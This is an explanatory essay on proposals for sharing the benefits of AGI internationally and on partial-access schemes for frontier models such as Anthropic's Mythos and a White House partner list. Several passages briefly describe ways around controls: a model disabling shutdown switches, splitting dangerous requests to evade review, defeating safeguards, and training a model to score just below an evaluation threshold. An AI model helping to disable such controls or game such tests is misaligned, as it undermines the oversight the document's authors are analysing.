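International plans promise to share more because they require more of other countries. Under the strictest, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), a single institution would develop all advanced AI while its members banned such work everywhere else. A country that joined would give up any frontier AI industry of its own, so it would want something in return. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) similarly describes benefit-sharing as compensation for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous models. Some plans add a penalty for staying out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one in which certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

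Sharing may also discourage rival projects, because a country that expects part of the benefits has less to fear from losing the race. But sharing AI technology itself could have the opposite effect, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025). A country that receives the technology may get close enough to the leader to think it can win, and so join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Sharing money or finished services carries less of this risk. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) advised the US government to help other countries get useful AI applications, partly so that they would want less frontier computing power of their own.

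Many advocates also think sharing is fair, since AI could put people out of work in countries that had no say in building it. Fairness can conflict with the aim of discouraging rivals. Poorer countries may want the skills and hardware to develop their own AI, which a project seeking a monopoly would want to prevent.

### How Intelsat shared a satellite network

The most detailed proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. In the early 1960s the United States had the technology to build the network alone. But it wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and officials feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries. The US committed itself to an international system without consulting its future partners, according to Forethought's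 *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat. Members invested capital and paid for the service they used. In exchange they got satellite links, a return on their investment, free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and the right to own ground stations. Their companies could win contracts in proportion to their country's investment, as long as their price and quality were competitive.

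Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the system. The United States began with about 60 percent, and its share could not fall below 50.5 percent, however many countries joined. But for 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent. On some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but could not block it if those three sided with Washington. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

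The allies accepted these terms because the United States promised to negotiate permanent ones later, by which time everyone expected its technical lead to have shrunk. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of votes at 40 percent, made regional systems easier to set up, and transferred management from COMSAT, a private company created by Congress, to Intelsat itself by 1979. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

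The United States kept its promise to renegotiate, but it gave up fairly little by doing so. It had already got the type of satellite it wanted, and its armed forces had their own classified system. American arms export rules even made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military programmes. A government could not separate an AI model's commercial and military uses as neatly, so it would have more to lose by giving up control.

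### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this design and includes a draft treaty. Forethought calls the proposal a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and ban frontier training outside the project unless the project permitted it. Taiwan could join later but would not be a founder, because leaving it out of the founding group might make China more willing to take part.

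The United States would own 52 percent of the project and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that neither attack members nor train very large models without permission. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages.

Founders would invest in proportion to their shares. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project cost that much, the eight smaller founders would owe $150 billion, or nearly $19 billion each on average. That average is more than nine times what Britain's public and private funders have put together for sovereign AI.

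Countries outside the project would receive 10 percent of its profits without paying anything. Half of that share would be split equally among countries and half by population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, the share would come to about $12 per person worldwide. Countries in good standing could also trade in AI products and buy hosted access to any models the project chose to open. They would have a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would get all this plus votes, a return on their investment and the right to buy advanced chips.

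The project would own the models, and releasing any weights would require two-thirds of the votes. This may protect the smaller members less than it seems to, because shares held by companies and individuals would carry no votes. If they bought 22 of the 23 percent on sale, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States alone would have two-thirds of the votes. Forethought's main proposal also requires six of the nine founders to agree, but the voting rules in the draft treaty omit this requirement.

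### Shares, discoveries and chips

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which people around the world could buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. In one version, a single American company would sell ordinary shares to anyone. It might reserve shares with 10 or 1,000 votes each for citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI. Foreign governments could also invest, perhaps up to 20 percent per country.

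Under Bostrom's plan, investors would get profits and votes but no right to use the models. He accepts that the host government might restrict sales to other countries, and even to its own citizens. He offers the plan as an alternative to nationalisation, so the company's model would not be state-held unless the government used its power to restrict sales to control the model's release.

Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer than a national project, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who are not American. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. He gets 0.96 for a national project that all Americans own equally, and estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. But the 0.96 applies only if the national project gives foreigners nothing.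 If it divided a tenth of its gains equally among everyone in the world, the coefficient would fall to 0.86. Taxes on the company's profits could also make Bostrom's plan more equal.

Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to begin with specialised systems for problems such as curing cancer. Once staff had checked that a discovery was safe to release, the consortium could give it to every member at almost no extra cost. General-purpose systems would come later, and members would then divide the economic gains, though the proposal does not specify how. Members would not necessarily see the consortium's internal research, because even a method for building safer AI might help someone build a more powerful system.

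Several groups have proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that more than 20 countries fund and run together. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results, so a faithful copy would have to publish its AI research. Bostrom thinks such a project could be fairer than a national one and more acceptable to other powers, but doubts that it could keep secrets with an international staff. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a related body, the Frontier AI Collaborative, which would build or acquire AI systems and distribute them to people whom commercial developers serve badly.

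Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would end up running AGI development. He wants close allies to join the project. A wider group of countries, including some that are not democracies, would be offered the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that it would not be used to attack them. In exchange, they would have to give up their own projects and accept safety rules. He based this offer partly on Atoms for Peace, and he only sketches it.

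O'Keefe's plan also borrows from nuclear policy. The countries that gain most from frontier AI would have to help other members, especially poorer ones. Recipients could choose from options that might include subsidised access to models, help with adapting them, computing power and cash. An international body and the other members would check that each country was following the rules. They could expel a country that wasn't, which would cut it off from advanced chips and software. This threat would work much better against a country that needs American technology than against the United States. O'Keefe thinks the plan would work best if private companies do most of the development, because governments may be reluctant to regulate their own projects.

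| Proposal | Who benefits | What they get | When | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's international project | Members and countries in good standing | Profits, hosted access and trade, plus chips for members | When the project makes a profit or opens a model | The founders |
| Bostrom's open investment | Shareholders | Profits and votes | From the day they buy shares | Courts, and perhaps treaties |
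| MAGIC | Member countries | Discoveries, then economic gains | After safety checks | Not specified |
| CERN for AI | Members, and everyone if it publishes | Research and joint control | Depends on the version | Member governments |
| Aschenbrenner's US-led project | Allies, and countries that give up rival projects | Peaceful uses and a promise of security | Once superintelligence exists | In effect, the United States |
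| Chips for Peace | Member countries, especially poorer ones | A choice of access, computing power, help or cash | Not specified | Other members, through expulsion |

### Would the benefits reach people?

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit-sharing into three kinds: resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. Chips and training data do the most to make a country independent, but someone could use them to build a dangerous model. Each is also of little use alone, since a country with chips still needs engineers and electricity.

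Hosted access spares recipients the cost of developing a model, and the provider can limit what they do with it. But about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection, and in January 2025 a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries.

Money is the most flexible benefit to share, because recipients can spend it on whatever they need most, including things unrelated to AI. It also gives nobody a dangerous capability directly. But it is hard to decide who should get it. Paying governments might enrich corrupt officials, and paying people directly would bypass their governments. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with internet infrastructure and specialised applications for health, farming and education, which would do some good even if the larger promises failed.

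### Would the holder keep its word?

All these plans ask countries to give something up before AGI exists in exchange for benefits that mostly come afterwards, when the project that holds the AGI may no longer need those countries. Suppose a project has promised other countries a tenth of its profits, and they could punish it for breaking the promise by withholding chips and closing their markets, which would cost it $50 billion a year. While its profits are $100 billion a year, breaking the promise would save it only $10 billion, so it does better to pay. If its profits rose to $1 trillion, breaking the promise would save it $100 billion, which is more than the punishment would cost. It might also have learned to make its own chips by then.

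Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme version of this problem. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the first project to build it might become powerful enough to act as a world government. The project could still hand over the weights or share its wealth, but nobody could force it to. Forethought does not know how likely this scenario is, because that depends on how fast AI improves and how concentrated the gains are. A project whose rivals were only months behind would have much more reason to keep its promises.

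The holder's wealth might also make it more generous, since a tenth of an enormous fortune is easier to give up than a tenth of a modest one. Bostrom points out that a fraction of one percent could make everyone rich if AI succeeds on the scale some people expect. Foreign aid is a discouraging precedent, though. Rich countries have long had a United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income, which they could afford, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023. Generosity would also do less to make the holder keep promises about control. A government might happily pay for vaccines and still refuse to share weights that would let another country challenge it.

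Private companies have tried to deal with the problem by committing themselves early. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies promise to donate much of any extremely large profits, and that they make this promise before they have a serious prospect of earning such profits. OpenAI made a similar commitment when it capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. In 2025, as its value rose and investors objected to the cap, it switched to ordinary shares, about a quarter of which went to the nonprofit. OpenAI had to negotiate the change with two state attorneys general, whereas a national government might be able to change its own promise just by passing a new law or withdrawing from a treaty.

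Benefits that countries already have, such as chips they have received or data centres they have built, are harder to take back if the project later stops cooperating. Some benefits can also be automatic, so that nobody has to decide each year to provide them. Intelsat's rules did not let it charge poor countries more than rich ones, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor ones paid less too. But the rule made Intelsat less attractive to its richest members, and Forethought lists it among the reasons they stopped supporting the organisation.

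Joint control is the strongest protection in these proposals. Forethought would put half of the project's computing power outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut the data centres down. It would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to decrypt them. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement, in which data centres stop working unless enough countries keep sending them coded messages.

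These measures would make it harder for Washington to take over the project, but they have gaps. A model's weights normally have to be decrypted while it runs, so the American data centres would contain usable copies. A model very good at hacking might help its holder disable the switches. A founder that used its switch would also lose its own access and profits, so it might hesitate to do so over a small violation. Countries outside the founding group would have no switch, so they would have to trust the founders to defend their 10 percent.

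Another weakness is that the treaty might be renegotiated when an AGI project is at its most powerful. Forethought wants permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner, because people will know more by then and will have AI to advise them. Intelsat's members, by contrast, renegotiated when the American lead had shrunk, which helped the weaker side.

Measures that make a promise more reliable for recipients can also make the project less safe. O'Keefe warns that a country might leave the agreement and keep the weights or chips it had received. The project can cut off hosted access, which avoids this risk but gives recipients little security. Dennis and colleagues add that a country could come to depend on a model for its public services and then have to accept the provider's political demands to keep using it.

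### How a promise becomes a demand for release

Once a project has promised benefits, other countries can ask why those benefits have not arrived, without first having to argue that they deserve any. If MAGIC's staff found a promising cancer treatment, members would want to know who was checking its safety and how long that would take. A project that had made no promise could answer such questions by saying that its work was secret.

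Forethought lists threats that other countries could use to make Washington accept a joint project while the US still needed their help, such as withholding chipmaking equipment, supplying China instead, or banning their citizens from working on American AI. They could use the same threats to demand an earlier release. A country that had stopped training its own models in exchange for benefits could also threaten to start again. This threat would weaken each year as the country's engineers left and its technology fell behind, so the country would have a reason to press its claim early.

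A share of profits would give foreign governments the same financial reason to want a release that public stakes would give voters. Under Forethought's plan, the project would also sell shares in stages to fund successive training runs, and investors would be less keen to buy the next batch if the last model was still unreleased. The project would then have investors waiting for returns, much like the companies it was supposed to replace.

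Giving some countries access would also lead other countries, and people at home, to demand it. An American company that could not use the model would object if a company in a partner country could. If the project met both sets of demands, a promise made to win over a few governments would have led to a general release.

As with payments to its own voters, a government could avoid some of this pressure by promising tax money or finished medicines instead. This would probably satisfy a country that mainly wanted to be richer or healthier. It would do much less for a country that feared domination, because that country would want some control over the model itself.

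## Can partial access relieve the pressure?

A government that won't release its model outright could share discoveries made with it, run it on other people's behalf, offer a version with safeguards, give selected partners access first, or release each model after a fixed delay. American AI companies tried most of these options in 2026, partly at the US government's request.

### How each arrangement works

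The most cautious option is to release only results. Project staff would ask the model for drug candidates, check them and publish the promising ones. Outsiders could not prompt the model, so they could not get it to do something dangerous. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) makes this argument about hacking. Since August, the company's business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their code and suggest repairs, but not to prompt it themselves.

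Some results are themselves dangerous, however. Anthropic intends the scanner for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source program, and an attacker who had one scanned would get a list of flaws in software that other people run. Checking results also takes a lot of work. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious in open-source projects. When Anthropic reported the figures, reviewers had carefully checked 1,752 of them and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were in fact serious. Drug candidates would take far longer to check, because they need laboratory tests and trials.

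The project could instead let outsiders choose the questions while its own staff ran the model. Astronomers share the Hubble Space Telescope roughly this way, submitting proposals that panels rank and staff carry out. Applicants to use the AI model would have to reveal their plans, which a company might consider trade secrets and an ally might consider intelligence. Someone could also split a dangerous project into requests that each looked harmless.

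This arrangement would need a large staff. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If 200,000 of them each sent one request a week, and each request took 15 minutes to review, the project would need about 1,250 full-time reviewers. Software could do most of the reviewing, but then an attacker would only have to fool the software.

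A safeguarded version can reach far more people. The safeguards that distinguished Fable 5 from Mythos 5 sent fewer than 5 percent of sessions to a weaker model, according to Anthropic figures in the newsletter Natural20. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the safeguarded version in a later pair scored 74.6 percent on a test of scientific tasks, and the restricted version 75.3. Security researchers lose much more, because the safeguards block their everyday work. The developer has to keep testing and repairing the safeguards, and anyone who defeats them gets the full model. A model that never had the dangerous abilities would avoid this problem, but it would probably be worse at other things too.

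Admitting trusted partners first makes most sense when they can reduce the danger for everyone else, as software companies do when they repair flaws before attackers find them. The project has to vet each partner and monitor its activity. Anthropic, for example, normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days so that it can check for misuse. A dishonest employee or a hacker who broke into a partner's network could still misuse the model.

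Under a fixed delay, everyone gets the model eventually. If the project finished a new model every three months and released each one after six, the public would usually be two models behind. A fixed delay costs little to administer, but it reduces the danger only if people use the time to prepare. Companies can repair a lot of software in six months, but six months is probably too short to develop and distribute a vaccine against an engineered virus. If testers found a new danger just before the release date, the government would have to break its promise or release the model anyway.

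| Arrangement | Agencies | Domestic firms | Voters | Allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | Rarely satisfied, since they want to use the model themselves | Satisfied if they can sell the results | Mostly satisfied, if the results include cures | Satisfied if they want the benefits, not if they fear dependence |
| Approved requests | Satisfied for planned research, not for urgent operations | Satisfied for research, not for building products | Satisfied only indirectly | Partly satisfied, but Washington sees their questions |
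| Safeguarded version | Dissatisfied if they want the blocked abilities | Mostly satisfied, except security firms | Mostly satisfied | Satisfied until Washington switches it off |
| Partners first | Satisfied if they are among the partners | Only the chosen firms are satisfied | Satisfied only indirectly, through safer software | Only the chosen allies are satisfied |
| Fixed delay | Satisfied if they can use the model during the delay | Satisfied if rivals take longer to catch up | Mostly satisfied, except patients who can't wait | Mostly satisfied, though always behind |

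### From 50 partners to an application form

Project Glasswing began in April with about 50 organisations. On 2 June Anthropic said it would add about 150 more, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on the software of most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic did not name the new partners or their countries, according to Business Today (2026), though the Financial Times reported that the countries included Australia, Canada and France.

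In the same announcement, Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. It released Fable 5 a week later. The safeguards may have been almost ready when Anthropic wrote the announcement, but an outsider who relied on it would have expected the restrictions to last much longer than they did.

After the June shutdown and the partial exemption for American institutions, Anthropic kept widening access. In August it offered $35 million in credits to organisations securing open-source software, and said it would let more security teams use its Mythos models. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2, priced at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often less than a word.) In seven months, a small programme for chosen partners had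 become more like an ordinary product, though applicants still had to pass vetting.

A state project would lack the commercial reason Anthropic had to admit more customers, but the same hospitals and software companies would still ask it for access. Each new partner would make it harder to explain why a similar organisation had to wait.

### The White House list

In July the White House reportedly moved to choose the partners itself. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reprints a CNBC report, cites two people familiar with the matter. One said future releases would need explicit government approval for each partner. A source said the White House would use Gold Eagle, its newly launched clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, to decide which companies could access new models. According to the report, this left the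 future of Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent, in doubt.

A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts could be true, because a company can make the formal decision while knowing which customers officials will accept, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

At the start of August, officials finished the voluntary review framework required by the June executive order and showed it to selected companies, but did not publish it. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer would have to limit its own employees' access to the model and log who used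 it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to release, so a review could delay a product that was otherwise ready to sell.

The exemption for open models gives a developer that dislikes the review an odd incentive to avoid it by publishing the model's weights, which is irreversible. But the framework is voluntary, so the developer could also just decline to take part.

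The framework was supposed to specify which trusted partners would get early access, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). After the August meetings it was still unclear who they were, or whether foreign governments could qualify. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that a place on the list might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". That month more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. According to The Next Web's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), they argued that secrecy helped the biggest developers, because smaller and open-source companies had mostly been left out of the discussions and could not prepare for rules they had not seen.

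Meanwhile, the companies continued their own programmes. On 3 September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to organisations in Daybreak and said that paying customers would get a safeguarded version within days. It kept the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

As of early December, the government is not publicly known to have released the framework, a list of trusted partners or instructions for joining. Its more recent measures mostly cover other matters. The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A White House task force that started work in October told developers to report incidents, according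 to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Organisations that want Mythos 5.2 apply to Anthropic, and it is unclear how much officials influence the company's choices. So the July report seems to have been wrong that the company programmes might disappear, but it may have been right about who has the final say.

### Would some access satisfy people?

Partial access works best when people need something specific. A hospital that wants its software repaired doesn't need a general-purpose model, and neither does a patient waiting for a drug. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. The programme also gave them a head start on repairs, which remain in place after the head start ends, though it was shorter than Anthropic expected. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months,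 but that same month a source described OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as "Mythos-like".

Partners may also become effective lobbyists. They have used the model, know what it is worth to them and may have built products on it. They would probably ask for fewer limits and newer versions, but might not want their competitors to have the same. RUSI points out that trusted partner status can be commercially valuable. Partners could therefore help a government defend its decision to withhold the model from everyone else.

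If the criteria for a valuable list are secret, officials can use places on it to reward a company that supported the president or punish one that criticised him. No published evidence shows that the White House has done this, but outsiders cannot check. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, over which courts have disagreed, gives them some reason to be suspicious.

Even an honestly chosen list would anger the organisations left off it. A regional bank without access would compete with a larger bank that could use the best model to find flaws in its own software, and attackers might target the regional bank instead because it was easier to breach.

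A partner could also use the model's answers to train a competing model. At Mythos 5.2's price, 100 billion tokens of answers would cost $4 million, about 2 percent of Belfield's upper estimate of $200 million for a frontier training run in 2026. The project could limit how much each partner collected, though a determined rival might use several accounts. Releasing only results gives much better protection, because training on a list of software repairs would improve a rival model relatively little.

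Partial access seems more likely to postpone demands for release than to end them. The restrictions on Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 all loosened within months, but their developers wanted to sell the models, and a state project might keep its restrictions for longer.

### Criteria, appeals and expiry dates

RUSI accepts that there are good reasons to give different users different levels of access. It objects to the secrecy of the American arrangement, in which a classified test determines which models are covered and officials don't disclose the partners. It argues that "trusted partner" can become a political label used in place of a technical one. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets out in public law when officials may demand access to a model to evaluate it.

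If the government published its criteria for choosing partners, a rejected hospital could find out what to improve, and journalists could notice when an unqualified company got access. The government could still keep its test of the models themselves secret, and it has a reason to, because a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it.

Rejected applicants could also have a right of appeal. Federal employees and contractors who are refused a security clearance can generally get a written explanation, as far as secrecy allows, and ask for a review. A company refused access to a model could have similar rights. People outside the office that refused access would hear the appeal, and they would have to decide within weeks, before the model was out of date.

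Expiry dates would make officials justify keeping a restriction. RUSI asks whether the 30 days in the June order are the minimum that a security review needs or "simply the period that proved negotiable". The dispute over the order's earlier draft suggests that bargaining played a part. But an expiry date achieves little if officials can renew a restriction as easily as they renew secrecy orders on patents. It would do more if an independent body had to approve each extension on the basis of new evidence. Partners' places could expire too, so that the first companies admitted did not keep their advantage indefinitely.

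If more applicants qualified than the project could serve, it would still need a way to choose among them. The panels that allocate time on the Hubble telescope rank proposals without seeing the astronomers' names, which makes favouritism harder. An AI project could have one office vet the applicants and another judge their requests without knowing who made them. It could also hold a lottery, as the manufacturer of a scarce multiple sclerosis drug did in 1993. A lottery wouldn't favour the applicants who need the model most, but companies couldn't sway the draw by lobbying.

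RUSI acknowledges that agreeing on shared standards takes longer than imposing restrictions, and suggests publishing basic criteria first. Even basic criteria would limit the government's freedom to refuse, because it would have to admit applicants who met them or explain why not. Some of those applicants would be companies or foreign governments it would prefer to keep out.
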